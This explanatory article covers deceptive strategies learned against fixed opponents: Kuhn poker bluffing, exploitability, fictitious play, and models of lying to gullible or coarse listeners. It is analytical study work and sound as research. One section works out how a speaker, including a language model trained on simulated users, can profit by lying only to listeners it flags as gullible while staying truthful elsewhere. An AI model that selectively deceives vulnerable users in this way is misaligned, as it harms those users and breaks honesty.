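# Deceptive strategies learned against fixed opponents, and how they fare against opponents that adapt

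## What it means to learn deception from an opponent that never changes

Many computer programs learn to play games, negotiate or hold a conversation by practising against an opponent and keeping whatever behaviour scores best. A fixed opponent is one whose way of playing does not change during that practice. Some of the behaviour that scores well against a fixed opponent is deceptive, such as a bluff at cards, a false statement or a feigned intention. Because the program has fitted this behaviour to one opponent's weaknesses, it may score much worse, or lose, against a different opponent, one that learns from experience, or people. The evidence on how often that happens comes from game theory, computer poker, simulated worlds, language models and studies of human players.

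Kuhn poker, a miniature card game from 1950, is a small example of the problem. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put a chip in the pot, take one card, and then either pass or bet one more chip. A player who faces a bet can call it, in which case the higher card wins, or fold and give up the pot. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) includes several crude opponents for this game. One of them, the "folder", folds to every bet, whatever card it holds. A program that practised only against the folder would learn to bet the jack, the worst card, every time, because every bet wins the pot. Another opponent, the "calling station", calls every bet when it holds a queen or a king. It always holds one of those when the program has the jack, so the same bet loses every time.

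### Learning, best responses and equilibrium

The usual method for such training is reinforcement learning. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour toward the actions that brought more of it. The result is a policy, or strategy, which is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation or the probability of taking each action. In poker the reward is the chips won or lost. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, because one player wins exactly what the other loses. It is also a game of hidden information, because neither player sees the other's card, which is what makes bluffing possible.

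The best response to an opponent is the policy that earns the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. In Kuhn poker, equilibrium play includes some bluffing. The player who acts second should bet a jack one time in three after the other player passes. The average result when both sides play an equilibrium is the value of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least that value on average against any opponent. But it does not maximise winnings against a player who makes mistakes, so a learner that trains against such a player has a reason to move away from equilibrium.

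### How a fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

Reinforcement learning rests on a model of a single decision-maker, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of reaching each next state after each action. Those probabilities must stay the same while the learner learns. A second player seems to break the model, since the next state depends on that player's move as well. If the second player's policy is fixed, though, one can average over its moves:

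P(x′ | x, a) = sum over b of π(b | x) × T(x′ | x, a, b)

Here x is the current state, a is the learner's action, and b is the opponent's. T encodes the rules of the game and gives the chance of reaching state x′ after both moves. π(b | x) is the chance that the opponent picks b. The opponent no longer appears on the left-hand side. In Leduc hold'em, a somewhat larger game with six cards and two rounds of betting, the folder that Murgoci and colleagues wrote folds 95 per cent of the time when it faces a bet. The learner treats this probability as part of the game, just like the odds of drawing a king.

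Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner playing against fixed opponents faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose optimal solution is a best response to those opponents. So if the best response contains bluffs, successful training will find them, because a chip won with a bluff earns the same reward as a chip won with a king. Hidden cards complicate the problem, but it is still a single-agent one, because the opponent's card becomes an unobserved part of the state. The problem also remains single-agent if the opponent has a finite memory, as long as that memory counts as part of the state.

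The reduction fails when the opponent is also learning, because the probabilities on the left-hand side change over time and the usual guarantees no longer hold. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the same reduction for stationary opponents but notes that assuming fixed policies is often unrealistic. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) adds that single-agent methods can fail when an opponent adapts to the history of the game.

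A fixed opponent is either a script written by hand or a frozen model from an earlier round of training. The main alternatives are self-play, in which the learner faces current or past copies of itself, and population training, in which it faces a growing or varied set of opponents.

### Exploitability, of the opponent and of the learner

Exploitability measures how much a policy can lose to an opponent that knows it perfectly. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give the formula for a two-player zero-sum game:

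ex(s1) = max over s2 of [v1 − u1(s1, s2)]

Here s1 is the player 1 policy being examined, and s2 ranges over every policy player 2 could use. The term u1(s1, s2) is player 1's average payoff when those two policies meet, and v1 is the value of the game to player 1. The bracket is therefore player 1's shortfall from that value, and the maximum is the shortfall against the best response to s1. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. When a game is too large to calculate the maximum exactly, researchers can train an opponent to approximate it, as in *Approximate exploitability* (2020).

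A policy learned against a fixed opponent can be far more exploitable than that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, suppose the training opponent plays rock 34 per cent of the time and the other two moves 33 per cent each. The best response is always to play paper, which earns 0.34 − 0.33, or 0.01 points per round, so the opponent's exploitability is 0.01. But a player who always chooses paper loses a full point per round to anyone who always chooses scissors, which is the most a policy can lose in this game. Johanson and colleagues call best responses "brittle" for this reason. Although a learner can win more in training against a weak opponent, training against a strong one does not guarantee that the learned policy will be hard to exploit.

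### What counts as deception

From here on, deception means behaviour that induces a false belief in another party and earns reward because it does so. It does not require outright lies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts true but misleading statements and strategic omissions as deception, provided the target ends up accepting something false.

An opponent that is only a table of probabilities has no beliefs in the everyday sense. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* offers a workable substitute for belief, in which the target accepts a proposition if it acts as though the proposition were true. A scripted player might call a bet when it holds a king but fold when it holds a queen. When it folds the queen, it acts as though the bettor held the king, so a bet with the jack deceives it.

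The folder in Kuhn poker is different, because it folds even the king, which no card can beat. No belief about the other player's hand would make that fold sensible. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, formally defines deception as requiring the receiver's action to be a rational response, under some model of limited rationality, to the belief it has formed. By that standard, the learner that bets its jacks against the folder exploits a defect without deceiving anyone. The habit it learns would still be a real bluff against an opponent who reads bets as a sign of strength.

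Definitions of deception differ on whether it must be intentional. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* adopts a definition from Ward and colleagues that requires the deceiver to cause the target's decision intentionally, whereas *AI Deception* considers only effects. This difference matters much less for a learner trained by reward. Training strengthened the behaviour because it produced a false belief, whether or not we say the machine has intentions.

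The definition also excludes several other ways of winning. A player can win by skill, by calculating odds better or reacting faster. It can win by confusion, behaving so strangely that the opponent's policy cannot handle the situation and no belief would make sense of the opponent's moves. It can also win by triggering a bug in the game's code. A language model that invents a fact has made an error if it has nothing to gain from anyone's reaction. Manipulation overlaps with deception, but it is influence that works through a person's weaknesses rather than good reasons, and it need not involve a false belief, as with flattery. It matters most where language models train on simulated users, which are models that stand in for people.

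### Why the rate and the profit need separate measurements

How often a learner deceives and how much it gains by deceiving can vary independently. In Kuhn poker, the player who acts first can bet the jack with any probability from zero to one third and still play an equilibrium policy, as long as it bets the king three times as often. Against an equilibrium opponent, all of these policies lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so a player who never bluffs from that seat can earn the same as one who bluffs with a third of its jacks. The opening example shows that the same bluffing rate can also produce different results, since betting every jack always wins against the folder and always loses against the calling station.

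Few poker studies report both quantities. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) is an exception, and it notes that most work in the field reports win rates and overlooks bluffing. It compared a reinforcement learner (DQN) with an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium (CFR). The two bluffed at different rates, but about the same share of their bluffs succeeded. Win rates alone would not have shown either result, because they also reflect good cards and well-judged folds. A study that reports only winnings therefore measures exploitation in general and provides only indirect evidence about deception.

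### Three tests of transfer

A policy transfers if its success against its training opponent carries over to other opponents. Researchers can test this in three increasingly severe ways.

The mildest test runs the learned policy against an unseen opponent, which is a fixed opponent that was not used in training. If the unseen opponent has the same weaknesses as the training opponent, the policy may do well without having learned anything general.

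An adapting opponent changes its play in response to how the learner has played against it. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, illustrate the difficulty with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4. Defection is the best response to any opponent that ignores the past. But tit-for-tat copies the other side's previous move, so a steady defector gets 1 per round instead of the 3 it would have got by cooperating steadily. The example involves no deception, but repeated bluffing runs the same risk, because an opponent who has seen enough bluffs can start to call. The problem comes from training against opponents that never react. Tit-for-tat also follows an unchanging rule, but it does react, so a learner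 that trained against it with the last move included in the state could discover cooperation.

The hardest test is to freeze the finished learner and train a new opponent specifically to beat it. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test suite for competitive Pokémon battles, notes that this gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the new opponent may fail to find the best counter.

In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman ran two of these tests on a soccer game played on a 20-square grid. He trained policies with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, and with minimax-Q, a variant that optimizes against the worst possible opponent. The table gives the percentage of completed games each policy won.

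| Method and training opponent | Random player | Hand-built player | Retrained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, second Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, second minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |

The top row is weaker evidence of overfitting to a fixed opponent than it seems, because the Q-learner that trained against another learner also scored zero against its retrained opponent. Littman attributes the zeros largely to the method, since Q-learning produces policies without randomness and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. He also attributes the gap between 26.1 and 76.3 to luck, and thinks a slightly different hand-built player could have reversed it. The experiment measured goals rather than deception, but it does show that near-perfect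 results against the training opponent are a poor guide to results on the harder tests.

Later work with retrained opponents suggests the same, though again for exploitation in general rather than deception specifically. In *FightLadder* (2024), a fighting-game benchmark, a policy from single-player training was easier to exploit than almost all of those from two-player training, but opponents trained to exploit them eventually won more than half their games against every method. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), an attacker rewrote its policy each round against a frozen target, and the target's earnings fell in the early rounds for all eight methods compared.

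Most studies test learned strategies against unseen opponents but not against opponents that adapt. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) notes that policy regret, the standard measure of learning against opponents that react, has received little attention in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Murgoci and colleagues describe non-adapting weak opponents as the "standard assumption" in their own field. Their Leduc poker program, which identifies its opponent's style from earlier hands, won 1.10 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per hand from its scripted training opponents and 1.16 from scripted opponents it had never met, so its ability to exploit opponents transferred well to unseen ones. They did not measure how the program does against opponents that adapt. One of their unseen opponents in Kuhn poker does change its style, but it switches between reckless betting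 and constant folding every 50 hands, whatever the program does.

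## How the opponent's calling habits decide how much a learner bluffs

A game even simpler than Kuhn poker is enough to calculate how much a learner will bluff against a given opponent, and how much that bluffing earns once the opponent changes. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* calls it Basic Endgame because it resembles the last round of betting in a real hand. The numbers below are original calculations for one set of stakes, except where a source is cited.

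Two players each put 1 chip in the pot. One of them, the bettor, draws a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose, with equal chance, and only the bettor sees which. The bettor can check or bet 2 chips. If the bettor checks, the player with the better hand wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 2 chips, and then the player with the better hand wins everything. The bettor's earnings are the chips it collects minus any it adds after its first chip, so the bettor earns 2 chips when the opponent folds.

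### When a bluff pays

A winning hand should always bet, since it earns 2 if the opponent folds and 4 if the opponent calls. The only real choice comes with a losing hand. Checking it earns nothing. Betting it earns 2 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability c, then:

value of a bluff = 2 × (1 − c) − 2 × c = 2 − 4c

This is positive only if c is below one half. For other stakes, the break-even calling rate is pot / (pot + bet). In the same pot, a bluff of 1 is profitable if the opponent calls less than two thirds of the time, and a bluff of 6 is profitable if it calls less than a quarter of the time. Against an opponent that calls 60 per cent of all bets, small bluffs therefore make money on average, while large ones lose it.

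Let β be the share of losing hands on which the bettor bluffs. Its average earnings per hand are:

½ × (2 + 2c) + ½ × β × (2 − 4c) = 1 + c + β(1 − 2c)

In this formula, β measures deception and the total measures exploitation in general. The total also equals 1 + β + c(1 − 2β). The opponent wants to minimize this total, so it should call more if β is above one half and fold more if β is below one half. The only equilibrium is at β = c = 1/2, where neither player can gain by changing its own rate and the bettor earns 1.5.

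The general formulas in Ferguson and Ferguson give the same rates. Their value for the game is 0.5 because they subtract the bettor's first chip. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* also finds that the opponent should call half the time when the bet equals the pot. In its example, the bettor appears to hold the winning hand a quarter of the time and should bluff with one in six losing hands.

These bluffs are deception in the sense used here. Before a bet, the opponent should expect the bettor to win half the time. After a bet from an equilibrium bettor, that estimate should rise to two thirds, because the bettor makes two honest bets for every bluff. A bluff therefore moves the opponent's belief away from the truth on that hand, even if the opponent knows the bluffing rate and is right on average. Folding to someone who seldom bluffs is reasonable, because the opponent's hand can beat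 only a bluff. The Kuhn poker opponent that folds even a king is making a mistake, because a king always wins at showdown.

### Two equally weak opponents

Suppose one fixed opponent calls 20 per cent of bets and another calls 80 per cent. The table gives the bettor's average earnings per hand against each of them, against an equilibrium opponent, and against an opponent that has worked out the bettor's policy and plays the best response to it.

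| Bettor's policy | Calls 20% | Calls 50% | Calls 80% | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs every losing hand | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bluffs half its losing hands | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Never bluffs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

An opponent's exploitability in this game is the distance between its calling rate, c, and one half. The 20 per cent caller and the 80 per cent caller are therefore both exploitable by 0.3, and the best response to either earns 1.8 in a game worth 1.5. But a learner trained against the 20 per cent caller bluffs constantly, while one trained against the 80 per cent caller never bluffs. Whether the learner bluffs depends on which side of one half c falls, so an opponent's exploitability alone does not predict whether training against it will produce deception.

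Constant bluffing earns 2 − c, where c is the fraction of the time the opponent calls, so it transfers to any unseen opponent that calls less than half the time. Against the opponent that calls 80 per cent of the time, it earns only 1.2.

Both learned policies earn less when the opponent adapts. If the opponent calls every bet, a constant bluffer earns 4 on half its hands and loses 2 on the other half, for an average of 1.0. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold to every bet, which also reduces the bettor's average to 1.0. The honest and deceptive policies are therefore both exploitable by 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 each gained in training.

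Whether the learner still comes out ahead depends on how quickly the opponent adapts. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) ran Kuhn poker tests against a "dynamic" opponent that played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a full best response for 900. If an opponent in the bluffing game similarly called 20 per cent of bets for 100 hands and then played a best response for 900, a constant bluffer would earn about 1,080 chips, compared with 1,500 for an equilibrium bettor. To match the equilibrium bettor, the constant bluffer would need the opponent to keep calling 20 per cent of bets for 625 of the 1,000 hands.

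Giving the learner more options can make its policy more brittle. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result by Cutler that a bettor that can choose its bet size does best by always betting the maximum, and they warn against letting the size depend on the hand. Training against an opponent that ignores bet size rewards that mistake. If the bettor may bet 1 or 2 chips and the opponent calls 20 per cent of bets of either size, the best response is to bet 2 with winning hands and bluff with 1. This raises earnings from 1.8 to 1.9. But the bet size now reveals the hand, and an opponent that notices will call every small bet and fold to every large one, reducing the bettor's earnings to 0.5.

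### Why best responses are extreme and equilibrium bluffing is mixed

Against a fixed calling rate c, the bettor's earnings change linearly with β, with slope 1 − 2c. Earnings are therefore highest at β = 1 when c is below one half, and at β = 0 when c is above it. Even a small bias in the opponent makes the best response extreme, as with the rock-paper-scissors player that slightly favoured rock. An opponent that calls 49 per cent of bets is exploitable by only 0.01, yet the best response to it is to bluff every time.

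If the opponent calls exactly half the time, the slope is zero and every bluffing rate earns 1.5. The learner then has no reason to prefer bluffing half the time, even though every other rate is exploitable.

A mixed policy chooses at random between actions. The equilibrium bettor mixes bluffs and checks so that the opponent has no good reply. One in three of its bets is a bluff, and a call risks 2 chips to win 4, so calling breaks even on average and the bettor earns an average of 1.5 chips whatever the opponent does. Knowing the exact bluffing rate doesn't help the opponent, because it still can't tell which bets are bluffs. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson describe concealment as the classical explanation for mixing, which they credit to von Neumann and Morgenstern. In their own model, each player assigns a probability to the opponent finding out its strategy.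 In the bluffing game, an equilibrium bettor earns the same amount if its strategy is discovered, while a constant bluffer's earnings fall from 1.8 chips in training to 1.0.

Constant bluffing can be safe, however, when the bettor has enough winning hands. Under the formulas in Ferguson and Ferguson, a bettor that holds a winning hand at least two thirds of the time at these stakes should bet every hand, and the opponent should always fold. Too few of the bets are bluffs for calling to be profitable, even if the opponent knows that the bettor never checks.

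With a second round of betting, the bettor must also decide whether to continue a bluff after a call. Ferguson and Ferguson solve this version for bets equal to the pot. If the bettor has a winning hand a quarter of the time, it should start a bluff with five twelfths of its losing hands, compared with one sixth with one round. If the opponent calls, the bettor should continue only two fifths of those bluffs. The opponent should call half the time in each round.

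### When both players keep adapting

If the learner retrains each time the opponent adapts, their strategies cycle. The opponent answers constant bluffing by calling every bet, so the learner stops bluffing. The opponent then folds to every bet, and the learner goes back to constant bluffing. The learner earns 2.0 each time it has just retrained and 1.0 each time the opponent has. Each round of training succeeds against the latest opponent, but both players remain as exploitable as they were at the start. Over a full cycle, the learner bluffs half the time and the opponent calls half the time, which are the equilibrium rates.

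Fictitious play makes use of this by having each player respond to the whole record of the other's past choices instead of only the latest one. George Brown proposed the method in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the payoff that each player's average strategy guarantees approaches the value of the game as the rounds go on. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, while later authors usually have them update at the same time. Robinson's proof covers both versions.

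Suppose the bettor in the bluffing game starts by always bluffing, the players update in turn, and each repeats its last choice when its options are tied. The bettor's average bluffing rate is 20 per cent after 5 rounds, 69 per cent after 13, 36 per cent after 25 and 61 per cent after 41. The swings keep shrinking, but the average takes about 5,100 rounds to settle within one percentage point of 50 per cent. In every round, the bettor's current policy is either to always bluff or to never bluff. Only the average is hard to exploit, so a developer who kept only the latest policy would end up with one of these two extremes.

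Convergence can be much slower in larger games. With two options per player, the classical bound on the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that all zero-sum games converge at least this fast. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a ten-option game in which halving the error takes about eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that this factor can be arbitrarily large. It is about 256 in their 76-option example.

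The guarantee has two other limits. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some games with many equilibria, a player's average strategy approaches the set of equilibria but never settles on one. The guarantee also fails for some games that are not zero-sum. Berger cites an example by Shapley, with three options per player, in which the averages never converge. Negotiation and advice are usually not zero-sum, so averaging over past opponents might not stabilise deception there.

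The theory predicts that mutual adaptation will keep bluffing near its equilibrium rate without eliminating it, and the available experiments show at least that bluffing survives. In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) trained card-playing neural networks that began to bluff without prompting and also learned to call each other's bluffs. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* trained its two programs against each other at the same time, and both still bluffed. These studies measured deception directly, but because their players were adapting to each other, they do not test the prediction that a learner will jump from no bluffing to constant bluffing as a fixed opponent's calling rate crosses the break-even point.

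### The same rules in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker gives both players a card, but the same arithmetic explains its bluffing rates. The pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so a bluff breaks even when the opponent calls two thirds of the time. If the first player bets a jack, the second player is equally likely to hold a queen or a king. It always calls with the king, so it calls two thirds of the time overall if it also calls with one queen in three. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) derives the same one-in-three rate for the second player. A learner playing first would therefore learn to bet every jack against a fixed opponent that calls with 30 per cent of its queens, and never to bet a jack against one that calls with 40 per cent.

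A call risks 1 chip to win 3, so it breaks even when one bet in four is a bluff. The first player must therefore bet the king three times as often as the jack, and the second player, who bets every king after a pass, should bet one jack in three.

In Kuhn's solution, a first player who never bluffs must still hide strong hands by passing with every king and betting it only in reply to a bet. Kuhn calls this underbidding. Most of the first player's equilibrium strategies involve both bluffing and underbidding. Murgoci and colleagues chose the equilibrium with the most bluffing and no underbidding as the standard opponent for their program. A study that counted only bets with jacks would miss the underbidding in the other equilibria.

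Kuhn also found that changing the stakes can remove bluffing from equilibrium play, even when the cards and possible moves stay the same. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the first player should never bluff and should pass with every king. If the bet is exactly twice the ante, neither player should bluff.

### What the model leaves out

The model describes the opponent by a single calling rate. A learner that faces several opponents and cannot tell them apart responds to their average rate, which may not match any of them. A learner can also compromise between a pure best response and equilibrium play, for example by using the restricted Nash response that poker researchers developed.

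Ferguson and Ferguson list several ways real poker differs from their game. The players seldom agree on the chance that the bettor holds the winning hand, and the opponent's hidden card gives it private evidence about that chance. Players also unknowingly give information away through hesitation or nervousness, which makes a bluff less effective than its frequency would suggest.

The game also has no language. A bluff looks the same as an honest bet, and the opponent can only call or fold. A listener can question a spoken lie, check it against other facts or find it implausible, so the listener's response depends on the particular lie as well as on how often the speaker lies.

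The model treats each hand separately, so a bluff doesn't affect how the opponent plays later hands. In repeated play, a caught bluff would lead the opponent to call more often, making later bluffs less profitable but later winning hands more profitable. A learner that considered future hands might therefore bluff either more or less often than the formula predicts.

Finally, the formula assumes that the learner finds the best response, which is much harder near the break-even point. A bluff earns 1.2 on average against an opponent that calls 20 per cent of bets, and about seven bluffs are enough to put that average two standard errors above zero. If the opponent calls 49 per cent, a bluff earns only 0.04 on average, and reaching the same confidence takes about 10,000 bluffs. With less training than that, the learner could end up with almost any bluffing rate by chance.

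## When lying pays if only some listeners are gullible

In the bluffing game, an opponent that folds to 80 per cent of bets could also represent a crowd in which 80 per cent of people always fold and the rest always call. Economic models of lying often assume a similar mix of listeners, some who believe what they hear and others who are wary.

### How many gullible listeners a liar needs

The calculations under this heading are original. Suppose a lie gains the speaker G from a gullible listener and costs L with a wary one, both compared with telling the truth. If a share g of listeners is gullible, the average gain from lying to everyone is:

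g × G − (1 − g) × L

This is positive when g exceeds L / (G + L). In the bluffing game G and L are both 2 chips, so the threshold is one half. Outside a card game, a liar who gets caught may lose a customer or a job, which would make L much larger than G. If G is 1 and L is 4, lying to everyone benefits the liar on average only when more than 80 per cent of listeners are gullible.

A speaker who can tell listeners apart does not need a gullible majority. Suppose only 2 per cent of listeners are gullible, which was the share of vulnerable simulated users in one experiment with language models, and the speaker recognises 90 per cent of them. Among 1,000 listeners, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 gullible ones and gains 18 by lying to them. Each wary listener that it flags by mistake costs 4, so it can afford four mistakes among the other 980 people, but not five. If t is the share of gullible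 listeners it recognises, lying to the flagged group pays when the rate of mistaken flags among wary listeners is below:

(g × t × G) / ((1 − g) × L) = (0.02 × 0.9 × 1) / (0.98 × 4) ≈ 0.46 per cent

At exactly that rate, 80 per cent of the flagged listeners are gullible. The speaker has found a small group that meets the same threshold as before, whereas lying to all 1,000 listeners would lose 3,900. A learner that detects the right cues could therefore gain from lying while telling the truth in about 98 per cent of its conversations.

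### Lying about where to attack

A listener's best reply depends on how often speakers lie, and speakers choose that rate with the listeners in mind. The threshold leaves this out because it assumes that wary listeners always see through a lie. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) works out both sides' choices together, starting from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and land in Normandy on D-Day. Messages in the model don't directly affect payoffs, and some players may be only boundedly rational. Crawford finds that in some leading cases, rational players exploit the less rational ones and are not fooled themselves.

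In a simplified version, with numbers chosen for illustration, an attacker announces one of two beaches and then lands on either. The defender can guard only one. The attacker earns 1 by landing on the unguarded beach and 0 otherwise. If every defender is sophisticated, announcements are worthless and the attacker earns one half on average. If 70 per cent of defenders are credulous and guard whichever beach the attacker announces, the attacker does best to lie every time. The lie beats every credulous defender, but sophisticated defenders expect it and guard the other beach, so the attacker earns 0.7 on average.

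If 30 per cent of defenders are credulous, an attacker that always lied would win only 30 per cent of its battles, because the sophisticated majority would always guard the beach it didn't announce. In equilibrium the attacker lies half the time, and sophisticated defenders disbelieve the announcement 71 per cent of the time. The attacker then wins half its battles whether it lies or tells the truth. Credulous defenders lose only half their battles, the same as if there were no announcements, because the sophisticated majority deters the attacker from lying constantly.

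In this game, liars can fool sophisticated defenders as well only if more than half of all attackers are honest. Suppose that 60 per cent of attackers always land where they announced, and defenders cannot tell which ones do. A sophisticated defender should then believe every announcement, even if it knows that all the other attackers lie, because 60 per cent of announcements are true. Each liar therefore beats every defender it meets.

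How listeners reach a decision also matters. Landi and Colucci (2006), in *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-receiver Games*, study a sender whose receivers decide by majority rule, with uncertainty about the types on both sides. All the pure-strategy equilibria they find are consistent with successful attempts to mislead the receivers. Sophisticated defenders in the landing game can protect themselves, but in a vote a wary minority is bound by the majority's decision.

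### Building trust and then spending it

Credulous defenders in the landing game believe everything, which few real listeners do. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) describes listeners with a milder weakness, who know how other people behave on average across a group of situations but not how that behaviour differs between them. The averages are correct, and the listeners draw logical conclusions from them.

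One of their examples is the belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose, with original numbers, that half of all people are manipulative. Manipulative people dislike eye contact, so they make it only in the 10 per cent of encounters where they have something to gain. The other half always make eye contact. Someone who knows only these overall habits will calculate the chance that a person who makes eye contact is trustworthy as:

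0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 91 per cent

Yet in the encounters that matter, everyone makes eye contact, so the true chance is still 50 per cent. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this mistake to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to give too little weight to the situation when judging someone's behaviour. In *A Theory of Deception* (2010), they apply the same approach to bargaining and identify a deceptive tactic that full rationality can hardly explain.

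The approach extends to a sender who tells the truth until the stakes rise. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) tested this on 417 people, mostly students in Paris. The game has 20 periods. In each one, the sender sees whether a hidden state is 0 or 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver picks a number between 0 and 1 and then learns the truth. A human sender earns the squared distance between the receiver's number and the true state, and the receiver loses the same amount. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth. Receivers know this and know that human senders lie half the time on average, but they do not know when.

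A coarse receiver assumes that a human sender is equally likely to lie in every period. Such a sender would tell the truth four times in a row only one time in 16. After four true messages, the receiver therefore puts the chance of facing the computer at 80 per cent and the chance that the fifth message is a lie at 10 per cent. The best time for a human sender to lie is then the fifth message, because the receiver picks a number only 0.1 away from it.

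A threshold for this tactic can also be calculated from the rules (original calculation). Against a coarse receiver, four true messages followed by a lie earn the sender 4.41 over the first five periods. Lying sooner earns at most 2.36, because one lie proves that the sender is human and the receiver retreats to the midpoint. Against a wary receiver, who plays the same way for four periods but picks the midpoint in the fifth, the delayed lie earns only 1.61. The gain G is therefore 2.05 and the loss L is 0.75, so the tactic is worthwhile if more than 27 per cent of receivers are coarse. This is far below the 80 per cent in the earlier example, because the sender gives up little in the truthful periods and the stakes are concentrated in one lie.

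In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, senders used this deception 28 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent if everyone were fully rational. It earned them an average of 361 points over the first five periods, while senders who lied sooner earned 292. If everyone were fully rational, both would earn the same. The calculation above gives 371 points for the deception if three quarters of receivers are coarse.

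Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of coarse players, three quarters, to fit the senders' behaviour, so the fit on that side is weak evidence. The receivers' behaviour is a better check. Among receivers who had seen no lie in the first four periods, 57 per cent trusted the messages at least as much in each successive period, up to and including the fifth, while 24 per cent became more cautious in the fifth. Variants of the game give mixed support. When only one sender in ten was a computer, full rationality predicted that use of the tactic would fall to about 7.5 per cent, but it stayed at 25 per cent. When the fifth period counted ten times as much, use fell to 19 per cent. Full rationality predicted a rise, but its predicted level, 18 per cent, was nearly right. When the game ended after the fifth period, only 5 per cent of senders used the tactic, which neither theory explains.

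### Levels of reasoning about other people

Coarse averages are one way to describe limited reasoning. Another is to count how many steps ahead a player thinks. In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, and each higher level plays the best response to the level just below. Suppose that in the landing game level-0 attackers tell the truth and level-0 defenders believe them. The higher levels follow from that:

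| Level | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes |
| 1 | Lies | Believes |
| 2 | Lies | Disbelieves |
| 3 | Tells the truth | Disbelieves |
| 4 | Tells the truth | Believes |

Level 4 behaves exactly like level 0, and the pattern then repeats, so more reasoning does not make an attacker steadily more deceptive or a defender steadily more suspicious. The advantage comes from being one step ahead of the other player. A learner that trains against defenders who believe its announcements learns to lie every time, as at levels 1 and 2, but it would earn nothing from defenders who disbelieve every announcement.

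Cognitive hierarchy models drop the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level below. A level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), which applies the idea to cyber defence, gives the usual formula for the share of opponents that a level-k player expects at level h:

f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)], where f(h) = e^(−τ) × τ^h / h!

Here τ sets how deeply people reason on average. If τ is 1.5, a level-3 attacker expects 69 per cent of defenders to be at levels 0 and 1, where they believe announcements, and the rest to be at level 2, where they do not. So it lies, whereas the level-3 attacker in the table tells the truth.

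These predictions depend on guessing other players' levels correctly. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) notes that a cognitive hierarchy player can respond optimally to any lower level, but only if its beliefs about the levels are right. It describes algorithms that estimate those levels from past behaviour. *Bounded Reasoning* instead assumes that its human defender is one level above its automated attacker, and warns that the recorded actions may not follow that ranking.

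### Noticing a deception without understanding it

A player who can model only shallower opponents never considers the true explanation of a deeper opponent's behaviour. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated this problem in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If not, both get nothing.

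The receiver believes that senders come in a few simple types. Some make offers at random, while others start near zero and raise their offer after a rejection, up to a limit. The receiver infers a sender's type from its offers. It rejects low offers from a sender that raises them, to push for more, but accepts any offer from a random sender because rejection achieves nothing.

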